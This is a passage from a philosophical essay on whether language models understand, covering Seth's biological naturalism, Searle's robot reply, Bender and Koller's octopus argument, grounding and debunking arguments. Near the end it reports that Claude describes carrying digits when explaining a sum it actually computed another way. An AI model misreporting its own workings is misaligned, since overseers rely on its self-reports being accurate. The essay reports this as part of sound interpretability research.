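Neurons are also living cells that have to feed and repair themselves. Seth cites research by Chintaluri and Vogels suggesting that some neurons fire partly to prevent a build-up of harmful chemicals. If so, the signals that neurons send each other are partly a by-product of cell maintenance, and a full explanation of a brain's activity has to include its metabolism. It doesn't follow that understanding a sentence requires metabolism, just as hunger may slow a translator's work without being part of knowing Portuguese.

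### Why complicated neurons don't rescue the argument from simple parts

Brains and language models don't do exactly the same thing, so a critic of machine understanding can reject the mirror argument's first premise. This doesn't save the argument from simple parts, which has a second premise, that nothing understands if it consists entirely of parts that don't. Even a neuron that does the work of 1,000 artificial units doesn't know what a hamburger is. The premise about parts therefore still implies that brains understand nothing, unless the critic is prepared to say that single neurons understand things.

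The critic could give up that premise and claim instead that understanding requires parts as complicated as neurons. But it is hard to see why the complexity has to be inside each part. If a group of simple units can do what one neuron does, a large enough network can have the same complexity in its connections. At 1,000 units for each of the brain's roughly 10¹¹ neurons, the network would need about 10¹⁴ units. That number is very large, but the difference is one of quantity, as Turing suspected.

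Complex cells also aren't unique to brains. Liver cells have an elaborate chemistry and repair themselves, but livers understand nothing. One important difference is how brain cells signal to one another, which artificial networks crudely imitate. Understanding may require both signalling and life, but a critic who thinks so needs a reason beyond the complexity of cells.

### Seth's case that life matters

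Seth tries to give such a reason for consciousness. He defends a form of biological naturalism, by which he means that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. The blog post *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* describes his article as probably the most developed case for the view.

Seth begins by criticising the assumption that the right computation would be enough for consciousness. Engineers design computers so that the same program can run on different machines. Seth sees no such division between program and machine in a brain, where electrical activity alters the connections and the chemistry, which in turn alter the activity. If what a brain does depends at every level on what it is made of, there may be no program to copy onto a computer.

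Seth also argues from energy use. A computer uses energy to correct errors so that every 1 stays a 1, which is why a program gives the same result on any machine. Brains use very little energy, so Seth infers that they can't be computing in this way, and that any computations they perform are probably inseparable from the brain's material. This may explain why evolution didn't produce brains that work like laptops, but it doesn't show that a computer couldn't achieve the same result using more energy.

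Seth's positive case for life goes roughly like this:

1. People don't simply receive a picture of the world. The brain continually predicts what its senses will report and corrects its errors, and what people experience is its best guess.
2. The brain also makes predictions about the body, such as its blood pressure. These serve mainly to keep the body in a safe state, and Seth thinks emotions and moods depend on them.
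3. So the brain's predictions may have evolved, in the first place, to keep the organism alive.
4. Staying alive isn't only a job for the brain. Every living cell continually rebuilds itself and maintains its own boundary, which computers don't do.
5. According to the free energy principle, a disputed theory in neuroscience, this self-maintenance also amounts to reducing errors of prediction.
6. The processes behind experience therefore run all the way down into the chemistry of living cells, and consciousness probably depends on being alive.

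If steps 1 to 3 are right, they help to explain why human experience is so full of hunger, pain and fear. They don't show that nothing else could have experiences, because something can outgrow the purpose it first served. Writing, for example, began partly as a way of keeping accounts, but people now use it to write novels. Seth thinks the claim that people can understand human consciousness only by considering life is easier to defend than the claim that consciousness depends on living material, though he leans towards the second as well.

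Seth (2026) put the case to general readers in January in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, which won the English-language award in the 2025 Berggruen Prize Essay Competition. According to its subtitle, consciousness is "more likely a property of life than of computation". Gardels (2026) introduced the essay in the same magazine under the bolder title *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious*. Seth himself says that his case "is not watertight" and may be wrong altogether, and he allows that something might be alive in the relevant sense without being made of carbon compounds.

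### Replies to Seth

Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes Seth's defence of a biological view but thinks relying so heavily on prediction is "probably a wrong turn".

Prediction is an awkward basis for separating brains from language models, since models learn by reducing their errors in predicting text. A commenter on the post *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* argues that anyone who accepts the free energy principle should think it more likely that language models are conscious. Seth can answer that a model's predictions don't keep it alive. That difference is real, but the argument then depends on self-maintenance, and step 4 includes no reason why self-maintenance should produce feeling.

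Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things. One of Seth's own examples supports this. The researcher Adrian Thompson used artificial evolution to configure electronic chips for various tasks. Some of the chips worked only because of where their components lay relative to the power supply, and others depended on the temperature of the room. The chips' behavior was inseparable from their material, yet they weren't alive. Seth also accepts that robots could have real needs for energy and repair, although they wouldn't produce themselves as cells do.

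Another commentary, *Diverse Intelligence*, cites hybrids of evolved and engineered materials, and unexpected abilities in very simple systems, and concludes that no one is likely to find convincing limits on what can be conscious. That seems too confident in the other direction. Some cases can be clear even if others are borderline, and strange borderline cases don't show that an ordinary computer is one of them.

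Seth's doubt that computers could be conscious is still reasonable after these replies. Every uncontroversial example of a conscious being is alive, and nobody has shown that life is irrelevant to consciousness. But every such being also has a nervous system that processes signals, so we can't tell from these examples whether consciousness depends on life, signal processing, or both.

### From consciousness to understanding

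Even if Seth is right, his conclusion is about feeling. He says his positive arguments "apply to consciousness specifically", and he treats intelligence differently because it concerns what a system can do. Like Searle, he thinks simulating something doesn't generally produce it, but he allows that a sufficiently accurate simulation of intelligence may count as intelligence. He suggests that computers might be incapable of some forms of intelligence. If so, computers will keep failing at certain tasks, and researchers can look for those tasks. In a footnote he mentions that genuine understanding might require a body in an environment, but he presents this as a possibility that doesn't depend on consciousness.

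A critic can still use Seth's view to deny that machines understand:

1. Only living things are conscious.
2. Only conscious things understand.
3. A chatbot is not alive.
4. Therefore a chatbot does not understand.

This argument involves no double standard, because people are alive and so pass the test that the chatbot fails. But Seth argues only for the first premise. The second, that understanding requires feeling, is what people disagreed about in the case of Z, the imaginary chatbot that excels at every language test and feels nothing. Seth gives those who already accept that premise, and so deny that Z understands, a reason to think that present-day chatbots lack feeling. But someone who says that Z understands can accept everything Seth says about life without changing their mind.

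### What a biological difference has to explain

To justify judging brains and machines differently, a critic has to name a biological process that machines lack and explain why understanding needs it. Schwitzgebel makes a similar complaint about consciousness in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, where he says it often isn't clear which property of animals computers are supposed to lack, or why it matters.

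NMDA receptors come closest to meeting these requirements. Scientists know that they let a neuron respond to combinations of nearby signals, and understanding a sentence plausibly depends on combining signals. But artificial networks can do this without the receptors by using more layers.

Nitric oxide is harder to judge. Suppose a drug blocked it in the brain, and people who took the drug could still read each word but could no longer follow a story. That would be good evidence that human understanding depends on nitric oxide but, as with the peptide that makes people thirsty, it wouldn't show that a machine needs the gas. The critic would have to find out what the gas does in the readers' brains. If it carried a signal to thousands of neurons at once that something important had happened, an engineer could send the same signal to thousands of artificial units. A critic who replied that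 the signal has to travel as a gas would need to explain what the gas adds to anyone's understanding of the story.

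## Whether contact with the world makes the difference

Someone who has eaten a hamburger knows what one looks like, how it smells when it burns and why a customer might refuse to pay for it. A program that answers questions about hamburgers may have received only words. Perhaps people understand because they connect their words with things they see, handle and need, while a machine has only symbols. That would be a relevant difference between them that doesn't depend on cells or chemistry.

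### The robot reply

In the robot reply to the Chinese room, researchers at Yale proposed giving the computer contact with the world by putting it inside a robot with a television camera, and arms and legs to hammer nails or pick up food. They claimed that such a robot, unlike Schank's program, would really understand.

Searle points out that anyone who gives this reply concedes that understanding takes more than handling symbols by rule. But he thinks the camera and the limbs add no understanding. He imagines himself inside the robot in place of its computer, still matching Chinese symbols according to English rules. Unknown to him, some of the symbols he receives come from the camera, and some of those he returns work the motors in the robot's legs. The robot might walk up to a hamburger, but he would know nothing about the hamburger, the camera or the legs. He concludes that the robot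 has no mental states and moves only because of its wiring and its program.

As before, the man's ignorance doesn't show what the whole system understands. But Searle also claims that the camera only delivers more symbols.

### What the eye sends to the brain

A person's brain also receives only signals from the eye. Light from a hamburger falls on the retina, the layer of light-sensitive cells at the back of the eye, which sends electrical pulses along the optic nerve. The pulses don't have the hamburger's shape or color. A tiny man in the brain who used a rule book to receive some pulses and send out others would never find out that there was a hamburger. If the ignorance of the man in the robot shows that the robot sees nothing, then the same argument shows that people see nothing.

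Searle can try to reply that in the brain, these pulses set off processes that produce experiences of hamburgers and thoughts about them. A program, he says, has no causal powers except "to produce the next stage of the formalism" when a machine runs it. This answer is consistent, but it no longer depends on contact with the world. It relies again on the brain's causal powers, which he hasn't identified.

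The robot's defender can also appeal to what the signals cause. The camera's signals change voltages in the computer, the voltages drive the motors, and the robot's hand closes round the hamburger. The camera then sends different signals because the hamburger has moved. This description doesn't prove that the robot understands what it is holding, but a description of nerve pulses and muscles wouldn't prove that a person does either. Searle knows from his own case that brains produce experiences, but that doesn't show that the robot's camera contributes nothing to understanding.

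In Searle's story, the camera's output reaches him as Chinese characters. If he received pictures instead, he would see a hamburger beside the character for it and begin to learn Chinese. But pictures would help him only because he has eyes and a brain that can interpret them. Pictures alone would not be enough for a robot, because its computer has to do that interpreting itself, starting from signals, as a brain does.

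### The octopus

Many critics of chatbots aren't thinking about robots at all. They object that a language model learns from text. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, gave the best-known version of this argument:

1. Form is whatever people can observe of language, such as marks on a page. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language, namely what a speaker intends to communicate.
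2. To understand an expression is to work out that intention from the form.
3. A model trained only to predict text receives only form.
4. Form alone doesn't contain enough information to show how it relates to anything outside language.
5. Therefore such a model can't learn meaning, however much text it receives.

Step 4 resembles Searle's axiom that syntax isn't sufficient for semantics, but it is about what a learner can find out.

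To illustrate the argument, Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages by an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see either island, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A, pretending to be B.

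The octopus handles small talk well. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building one and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but it has noticed that these words appear in similar contexts to "nail" and "mango". It sends a reply B often gave to messages about those, "Cool idea, great job!" A may be satisfied, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Later, an angry bear chases her. She grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, and the octopus has no idea what she is talking about. Bender and Koller say that this would expose the octopus if A survived. When they typed a similar plea into GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!"

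The double standard objection doesn't refute this argument as it stands. Bender and Koller object that the octopus lacks something people have while learning a language, not that it works by simple steps. They would give the same verdict on a person who had only the telegraph. They also cite evidence that the difference matters to children. Toddlers learn an object's name from an adult who is paying attention to it with them, but not from someone speaking behind a screen. Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German.

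The Dutch children apparently didn't learn German grammar from television either. Yet language models do learn grammar from text alone, as Bender and Koller accept. So a child's failure to learn something from passive exposure doesn't show that a model will fail too.

### Replies to the octopus

An octopus that had overheard only two people would know very little about bears. One that had read everything people have written about bears, sticks and rope would know that rope can hold sticks together and that a bear is much stronger than a person, and could give A useful advice even if it couldn't recognise a bear. Today's chatbots do far better with A's question than GPT-2 did.

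Bender and Koller expected the objection that a system could learn to understand from enough text. They answer that people always have new things to communicate, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. But an octopus that had learnt how ropes, sticks and weights are related could combine this knowledge to answer a new question, without having memorised the reply or knowing what the words refer to.

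They can still say that the octopus couldn't pick out a coconut from a row of objects, so it doesn't know what "coconut" means. Similarly, they say that if a system that had learnt only from text translated accurately, a surprising consequence of their argument would be that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. This is consistent, but their case then depends on step 4 and no longer on what the octopus says to A.

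In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023, revised for publication in 2026), Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that form and meaning are so neatly separate. People usually report events in the order they happened, as in Caesar's "Veni, vidi, vici" (I came, I saw, I conquered). They also use words together partly because the things those words refer to occur together. Text therefore contains a good deal of information about how the world is arranged. This weakens step 4 without refuting it, because a learner might work out the arrangement and still not know which things were arranged that way.

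Havlík (2023), in *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, argues that even following rules for symbols requires "minimal semantic contents", since the computer must identify each symbol and its place among the others. But Searle can tell the symbols apart in the Chinese room, and this doesn't help him learn which one means "hamburger".

Bender and Koller also limit the octopus argument to models trained only to predict text, though people often assume it covers more. They allow that a system might learn some meaning from text paired with photographs, or from conversations with a record of whether they succeeded. They call it ridiculous to train a model on text and a separate set of unlabelled photographs, then ask it how many dogs in a picture are jumping. But models that learn from pictures together with their captions can answer questions about pictures, and companies also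 train most chatbots on people's judgements of their answers. Anyone who uses the octopus argument against such a model has to show that this extra training doesn't supply what the octopus lacked.

### The ambiguity barrier

The 2025 paper that offers a "semi-formal proof" against language models, *Large Language Models Understanding*, turns a similar worry into mathematics. It treats a language as a one-to-one matching between a set of concepts and a set of words. Speakers learn the concepts, the words and the matching. They also come to share a table of probabilities, which gives the chance of each word in each context:

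P(word | context)

A language model starts with the words and learns only the table. The argument then goes like this:

1. Imagine two communities, such as people and intelligent ants, whose worlds are so different that they share no concepts.
2. They might happen to have the same number of concepts, and so the same number of words.
3. Words are arbitrary, so both communities might use the same ones.
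4. Their tables of probabilities might also be the same, or nearly so.
5. A model that has learnt the table then can't tell whether "bread" stands for the people's concept or the ants'.
6. Therefore the model's words have no meaning for it.

The paper supports steps 2 and 4 with the slogan "what exists, is possible". The table of probabilities for human language exists, so human language can have such a table, but it doesn't follow that creatures with entirely different concepts could have the same one. The ants would need words that occur in the same patterns as "bread", "oven" and "hungry" in every context. If their concepts were related to one another in all the same ways as ours, it would be much less obvious that they shared none of our concepts.

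Even if step 4 is right, human learners face the same problem. A child's brain receives pulses from the eyes, ears and skin. Suppose two worlds would send the brain exactly the same pulses, one containing bread and the other a computer that simulates bread. The child can't tell from the pulses which world it is in. By the reasoning in steps 5 and 6, the word "bread" has no meaning for the child either.

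*Large Language Models Understanding* says people escape the ambiguity because they learn their world's concepts as well as its words. But they have to learn those concepts from the pulses, so this explanation assumes the problem is already solved. A more plausible explanation is that the child means bread because actual loaves caused the pulses. A defender of the model can reply that its training text was written by people who ate actual loaves, and that no ants contributed to it. If real causes settle what the child means, they might settle what the model means too. It would be a double standard to let the child rely on real causes while requiring the model to work everything out from the table.

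A child who hears "bread" while looking at a loaf can rule out far more meanings than someone who only reads the word. But seeing the loaf doesn't rule out every other meaning, and the child still has to learn that "bread" isn't the name of the crust.

The paper also says that language models evidently have no set of concepts, whereas researchers have found human brain cells that respond selectively to Jennifer Aniston. But researchers could find those cells only by recording from brains, and they can examine trained models too. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe Othello-GPT, a network that learnt the board game Othello only from lists of moves. Its internal states recorded whether each square was empty or held one of its own or its opponent's pieces. When researchers changed the record of one square, the network's predictions changed to match the altered board.

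### Which connections count

If the real causes of a word's use help to fix its meaning, it matters which kinds of connection are necessary. Philosophers and linguists have proposed several, and machines differ in which ones they have:

| Connection | Model trained on text | Model trained on text and images | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal links to things | Indirect, through writers | Indirect, through writers and photographers | Direct, through its sensors |
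| Sensing and acting | Neither | Takes in pictures but doesn't act | Both |
| Use within a community | Learns from people's writing and can converse | Can also discuss a picture with someone | Can also attend to an object with someone |
| A history that makes errors possible | Plausibly, if training rewards accuracy | Depends on the training | Clearest if training rewards successful action |

Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it. A text-only model is causally linked to things through the people who wrote about them. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that people often rely on such indirect links too. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can talk about it because they learnt the word from others. So it would be a double standard to require direct contact for every word a machine uses.

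Requiring direct contact for some words isn't a double standard. People have handled water and stones, and they use this experience to make sense of what they hear about uranium. A text-only model has no such experience. Harnad compares a machine with only symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where each definition leads only to more Chinese. In a 2026 blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that complete dependence on other people's contact with the world is a substantial difference, but they think it affects how a model's states come to be about things, not whether they are about things.

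A model that takes in pictures can connect the word "football" with an image of a football. But Coelho Mollo and Millière object that this only connects one internal state to another and leaves unexplained how the image comes to be about footballs. The same is true of nerve signals from the eye, so sensing alone can't explain this for people either.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, thinks this approach has the order backwards, because contact with things comes before words. A cat chasing a mouse is in close contact with it without having any words. A child has chased, stroked and perhaps feared cats before learning the word "cat", and connects the word to those experiences. If words need such experiences to have meaning, a text-only model doesn't understand them, and neither does a model whose only contact with the world is through pictures. A robot wouldn't understand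 them either unless things mattered to it as they do to a child. If Cojocariu is right, this is a relevant difference between people and machines, but the fact that children learn in this order doesn't show that every learner must.

**Use within a community.** People settle what their words mean partly by checking with one another. A chatbot can ask what someone meant, and a robot with a camera could look where someone was pointing. But Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that conversation can only coordinate meanings that the speakers already have. Two people who each had only a Chinese dictionary to learn from wouldn't find out what the words referred to by talking to each other. A text-only model, however, talks with people who know what the words refer to, so it is more like someone who has heard of uranium only from physicists.

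Many philosophers think that causal links alone can't explain belief, because a belief can be mistaken, while smoke carries information about fire but can't be mistaken about it. One proposed addition is a history of selection, which gives a thing a function it can fail to perform. A heart has the function of pumping blood because pumping helped earlier hearts' owners to survive, so a heart that doesn't pump is malfunctioning. Likewise, natural selection gave some cells in the visual part of the brain the function of detecting edges. These cells make a mistake when they respond to edges that aren't there, as they do when someone looks at a drawing called Kanizsa's triangle.

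Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training can give a model's internal states a function too. If judges compare pairs of answers and choose the more accurate one, training on their choices strengthens the states that lead to accurate answers. Those states then have the function of carrying information about the world, and they fail at it when the model says something false. Coelho Mollo and Millière think predicting text might sometimes have the same effect, as with Othello-GPT, but they are less sure of this. They also doubt that a model gets such states merely by learning to match pictures with captions.

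Cojocariu replies that the model's link to the world comes from the people who judge its answers. A frog goes hungry if its fly detector misfires, whereas a model's states survive if people approve of the answers they produce. The people are therefore the ones in contact with the things the answers are about.

This is a fair point about text-only models, since judges who share a mistake will train the model to repeat it. But children also learn from the approval of people who know more. A child who points at a fox and says "dog" may learn the difference because a parent says no. If learning from a judge rules out meaning, then much of what children learn may lack meaning too. Cojocariu could answer that the child can look at the fox again, whereas the model has only the judges' word.

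An account based on history also has an odd consequence. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained model whose random starting numbers happen to match a trained model's final numbers exactly. It would give the same answers, but they say its states would be about nothing. They say the same of a perfect copy of a human being that lightning creates by chance in a swamp, so they aren't guilty of a double standard. But anyone who regards understanding as an ability will find it hard to believe that a copy that can explain a joke understands nothing.

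Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that language models understand anything. They say that edge-detecting cells represent edges without understanding them. If they are right, a machine can have the necessary connection with the world and still lack understanding.

### A language model in a robot

A robot body doesn't automatically supply the missing connections. In an early system called SayCan, a language model broke an instruction into simple actions, which separate software carried out. The results of those actions never changed the language model, so Coelho Mollo and Millière think its words gained nothing from the body. They expect more from networks whose training links seeing, acting and succeeding. Their 2026 post gives Google's Gemini Robotics and the π-series from the company Physical Intelligence as examples.

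General-purpose language models can now control robots as well. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) had such models control a simulated humanoid robot in ten household and industrial tasks. Anthropic (2026) found that language models working with physical robots mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that engineers had already trained.

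The need for a controller isn't a good reason to deny that the model understands what the robot is doing, since a person who picks up a loaf doesn't work out which muscle fibres to contract either. How the model responds when the robot drops the loaf matters more. If it changes the robot's grip and later expects similar loaves to slip, then its use of the word "slippery" depends on actual loaves as well as on what people have written about them. A critic could still object that the camera sends the model only numbers, but would then have to explain why the pulses in a person's optic nerve are a better basis for understanding.

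## Whether explaining a model by its arithmetic or training rules out understanding

Someone who objects that a robot's camera sends a language model only numbers could say the same of all the model's other input. Today, people who make this complaint usually say either that a model only multiplies matrices, which describes its mechanism, or that it only predicts the next word, which describes its training goal.

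A matrix is a grid of numbers. In a language model it holds the weights of a whole layer of artificial units, so multiplying a list of inputs by the matrix gives all the units' weighted sums at once. Companies first train a language model to predict the next word. The model gives a probability to every word or part of a word that might come next, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the right one more probable. Programs that recognise faces also multiply matrices, though they don't predict words, and a simple program can predict words badly without matrices by looking up how often each word follows another. So knowing that a model multiplies matrices and predicts words isn't enough to know how it arrives at a particular answer.

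Aaronson, who calls this habit justaism, complains that it confuses what AI will be able to do with whether it really thinks. A commenter on his blog insisted that GPT doesn't interpret sentences or learn, but only seems to. Aaronson replied that in that case it won't change civilisation either, and will "only seem-to-change it". His reply is effective against people who use the slogans to predict that models will never amount to much. It doesn't settle whether models think, and Aaronson accepts that someone could grant them every ability in question and still deny that they do.

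He also criticises people who keep raising the standard. People treated chess as the height of human insight until a computer beat Garry Kasparov, then they treated Go that way, and in 2024 he expected the International Mathematical Olympiad to come next. AFP reported in July 2026 that two companies' systems had scored full marks there. A critic could avoid moving the standard by saying that no achievement would count as understanding, because arithmetic explains them all. This resembles the reaction Turing described, in which people find any mechanical method "rather base", but it can also be a serious debunking argument.

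### Four debunking arguments

Grzankowski and colleagues sort debunking arguments by what they rely on and what they conclude. An argument may rely on how a company trained the model, or on how the model produces its answers. It may conclude that mental states are superfluous, because something else already explains the behaviour, or that they are out of the question, because the model lacks something they require. Their examples are roughly these:

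| | Mental states are superfluous | Mental states are out of the question |
|---|---|---|
| **Training** | A model says that it has experiences because its training text includes people's descriptions of theirs. We can't infer from what it says that it is conscious. | Understanding comes from conversations in which speakers work out one another's intentions. A model learnt to predict words instead, so its fluent text is no evidence of understanding. |
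| **Mechanism or function** | Predicting the next token fully explains why a model seems to assert things, so there is no need to suppose that it believes them. | Only things with bodies can feel pain. Multiplying matrices involves no body, so a model that avoids "pain" in a game gives no evidence of feeling any. |

Like the octopus argument, the arguments in the right-hand column depend on a claim about what a mental state requires. Grzankowski and colleagues think critics seldom establish such claims. For example, it isn't obvious that a model never represents what its readers have in mind. Companies also train models on people's judgements of their answers, and tracking what people want would help a model please them. People also disagree about whether consciousness requires a body.

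An argument that mental states are superfluous has to meet two conditions. Its alternative explanation must be incompatible with the mental one, and it must be the better of the two. If the wind slammed a door, there is no need to suppose that a burglar did. But explaining the slam by the movement of air molecules doesn't show that there was no wind.

### One sum explained three ways

Suppose a woman and a language model both add 36 and 59 and get 95. The woman uses the method she learnt at school. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this sum.

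| Explanation | The woman | The model |
|---|---|---|
| Small parts | Neurons send signals to other neurons, and some of them move her tongue. | Artificial units multiply, add and pass on the results. |
| Procedure | She adds 6 and 9, writes down 5, carries 1, and adds 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. | One pathway estimates that the answer is near 92. Another works out from the final digits that it ends in 5. Together they give 95. |
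| Knowledge | She knows how to add. | It knows how to add, if models know anything. |

The woman carries the 1 through the signals of her neurons, so those signals don't rule out her carrying it. Her carrying the 1 also doesn't show that she doesn't know how to add. Likewise, the model finds the final digit through its multiplications. Grzankowski and colleagues therefore argue that the debunker must either accept that the same reasoning debunks human minds too, or explain why arithmetic rules out knowledge in the model when neurons don't rule it out in the woman.

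Some philosophers worry that if physical causes, here the activity of her cells, are enough to move her tongue, her knowing the answer seems to play no part. Jerry Fodor, whom Grzankowski and colleagues quote, thought that if a person's wants don't literally cause their actions, "it's the end of the world". A debunker who accepts that knowledge plays no part in what people say has no double standard, but can no longer say that they deny machine understanding because they understood an argument against it.

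Most debunkers would rather say that the two cases differ. They might reply, as Block did about brains and crowds, that people already know that something made of cells can have knowledge. But this doesn't show that a system that works by arithmetic can't have it.

Training a model to predict text doesn't obviously rule out knowledge. As Grzankowski and colleagues point out, completing "2 + 2 =" is an addition problem, and completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is an exercise in logic. Learning to predict a wide range of text includes thousands of such tasks. A model might fail to learn addition from them, but we can't tell whether it learnt addition just from the claim that it "only learnt to predict text".

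### What the simpler explanation leaves out

Even where the explanations compete, the debunker has to show that the arithmetic explanation is better. Its main advantage is that it assumes less, since everyone agrees that the multiplications happen. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that it also predicts very little. To test whether children can track other people's beliefs, psychologists tell them a story in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and Anne moves it while Sally is away. A child who understands says that Sally will look in the basket. A model that passes this test by tracking beliefs should also cope with new stories about lost keys or hidden letters, while one that passes by matching the story to a familiar one should fail when the details change. The explanation that the model multiplies matrices fits both possibilities, and it would fit any other answer the model gave.

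Describing the procedure a model follows explains more than describing its arithmetic. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) presents experiments in which researchers took the part of a model that handles the last digit and copied its activity from one sum into another, 347 + 231 = 578. If that part handles only the last digit, the answer should change to 572. If it also carries, the answer should change to 582. The results suggest that carrying happens elsewhere in the network. Nobody could have predicted this just from knowing that the network multiplies and adds.

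Queloz and Beckmann make a similar point about a doctor who has to decide whether to trust a model's diagnosis. The model multiplies matrices whether its diagnosis is brilliant or absurd, so the doctor needs to know what it is relying on. Queloz and Beckmann describe an experiment in which GPT-2 learnt to reliably tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, but did so by relying on the actors' names. Replacing a name with that of an actor who usually appeared in reviews of the other kind often reversed the model's classification.

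The debunker can accept all this and still describe the difference without mentioning understanding, by saying that one model tracks the causes of the disease while another tracks names. Queloz and Beckmann answer that this brings understanding back "in all but name", because philosophical accounts of understanding draw very similar distinctions. But people distinguish reliable thermometers from unreliable ones without supposing that either kind understands the weather. The doctor does need to know more than that a model is "only" doing arithmetic, but it is a further question whether the distinction she needs is one of understanding.

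### Whether brains also learn by prediction

In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (February 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argued that people who call a model a next-word predictor confuse what shaped it with what it does. Evolution selected people for surviving and having children, but a person doing a sum is not thinking about having children. Alexander added that a brain also learns largely by prediction within a single lifetime. A child learns to add partly because only addition correctly predicts the teacher's next word after "three plus three is".

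Like Seth, he thinks the brain constantly predicts its sensory input. According to predictive coding, the theory he relies on, the brain learns by changing its connections to predict better next time. Good predictions about tigers require knowledge of tigers. On this view, learning to predict gives both brains and language models a working picture of the world, which they can then use to think.

Alexander's best example is a case where the model is just predicting a token. Anthropic's researchers studied how Claude decides where to end a line of text. Claude tracks how many characters it has used with sets of numbers that trace a spiral in six dimensions, and it compares that count with the length of the line by rotating the spiral. Training that rewarded only correct predictions therefore produced a model that counts characters.

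Alexander's claim about brains is less well established. He says neuroscientists increasingly treat predictive coding as a key principle of the brain, but the theory is still disputed, and Godfrey-Smith thought Seth's heavy reliance on prediction was probably a mistake. Even if brains do predict constantly, that wouldn't show that people learn most of what they know by predicting. Alexander admits that his story about the teacher is an oversimplification.

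The two kinds of training also differ more than Alexander's phrase "very close (not exact) analogue" suggests. A child can change what she senses by turning her head, dropping the cup or asking why, while a model in training receives text that other people have written and cannot affect what comes next. A model's predictions also serve as its output, but a child who answers "six" is usually trying to answer the teacher, not to predict what she is about to hear.

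The argument doesn't need predictive coding, though, because the comparison with evolution already shows that a process can select for one thing and produce something that does another. Evolution selected for survival and produced both mathematicians and oysters. Likewise, training a model to predict words implies neither that it only matches words nor that it understands.

### What people imagine their own understanding to be

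In *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, Masley (2026) argues that people misunderstand the human mind when they compare it with AI. He thinks most people picture the mind as a cinema with a small version of themselves inside, watching. In *AI and Folk Cartesianism*, he describes three beliefs that make up this picture: that a unified self is separate from mental processes and observes them, that people know their own inner experience with complete certainty, and that all knowledge rests on first-person experience. He thinks all three are probably wrong, or at least not obvious.

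If Masley is right, people who deny that models understand have often made an unfair comparison. They look into a model, find multiplication and no inner observer, and conclude that nothing there understands. But a scientist who looked into a brain wouldn't find an inner observer either, so the lack of one doesn't distinguish models from brains.

Masley claims that human thinking and understanding mostly don't depend on consciousness. He uses Block's distinction between phenomenal consciousness, which is felt experience, and access consciousness, which is information being available to many parts of a mind at once. Where understanding does depend on consciousness, Masley thinks it needs only access consciousness, which a model could have while feeling nothing. He doesn't argue that models feel anything.

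Masley compares "understand" with "lift". Only people and animals once lifted things, but nobody objects to saying that a forklift does. The comparison is less helpful than it looks, because people agree on when a crate has been lifted but not on what it takes to understand a sentence. A critic can also reject the idea of an inner spectator and still hold that understanding requires felt experience. Masley has a stronger argument against people who infer from "it can't really think" that a model will never discover anything new. Models have since settled open problems in mathematics, so that prediction was wrong whatever "think" means.

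### Where debunking works best

The most convincing of the four arguments concerns the sentences models produce about feelings. People have written a great deal about being lonely, in pain or afraid of death, and a model trained on that writing will produce similar sentences. Grzankowski and colleagues think this training plausibly explains the sentences fully, and that this explanation does compete with the suggestion that the model feels these things.

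Children also learn to talk about pain from other people, as an objector might point out, but this learning explains only why a woman knows the word "headache". Having a headache explains why she uses it this afternoon and didn't this morning. A model's training text contains both the words and the situations in which people use them, so it can also explain when the model uses them.

The training text is full of reports of loneliness, and a model can produce one that fits the text perfectly whether or not anyone is lonely. The same reasoning works much less well for sums, although the text is full of those too, because a model needs some way of getting the right answer to a sum that nobody has written down before.

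In at least one case that researchers could check, a model also misreported its own workings. When asked how it added 36 and 59, Claude describes adding the ones, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. Queloz and Beckmann point out that this method is sound but isn't the one Claude used. Claude probably learnt how people describe doing sums and repeated the description. Training could presumably produce false reports about feelings in the same way.

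This removes a reason to think that models have feelings, but doesn't show that they have none. It counts against understanding only if understanding requires feeling. Grzankowski and colleagues think it can be legitimate to ascribe beliefs and knowledge to a model in a modest sense, for example if a belief is an internal state with the right content and effects, but they recommend much more caution about consciousness.

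### Looking inside the model

If the arithmetic doesn't settle whether a model understands, knowing what the arithmetic achieves might help. Interpretability researchers try to find out which parts of a network represent what, and how those parts affect one another.

Queloz and Beckmann describe a 2025 case in which researchers at Anthropic told Claude 3.5 Haiku about a woman who was thirty weeks pregnant and had pain in her upper right abdomen, high blood pressure and mildly abnormal liver tests. The researchers asked which other symptom to check for. Claude's leading answer was "visual disturbances". A doctor would say the same, since the patient probably had preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy. But Claude might have reached this answer only because those words often occur near the words for the other symptoms.

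The researchers trained a second network to reproduce Claude's calculation using units that were mostly inactive, each of which tended to respond to one recognisable idea. They then worked out how much each unit contributed to later ones. The symptoms activated units for preeclampsia, which activated units for its other symptoms. Units for a rival diagnosis, a disorder of the bile ducts or gallbladder, were also active. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia units, Claude instead asked about loss of appetite, which fits the rival diagnosis. The second network only approximates Claude, and the experiment covers only one answer, but it is good evidence that Claude got from the symptoms to that answer by way of the disease.

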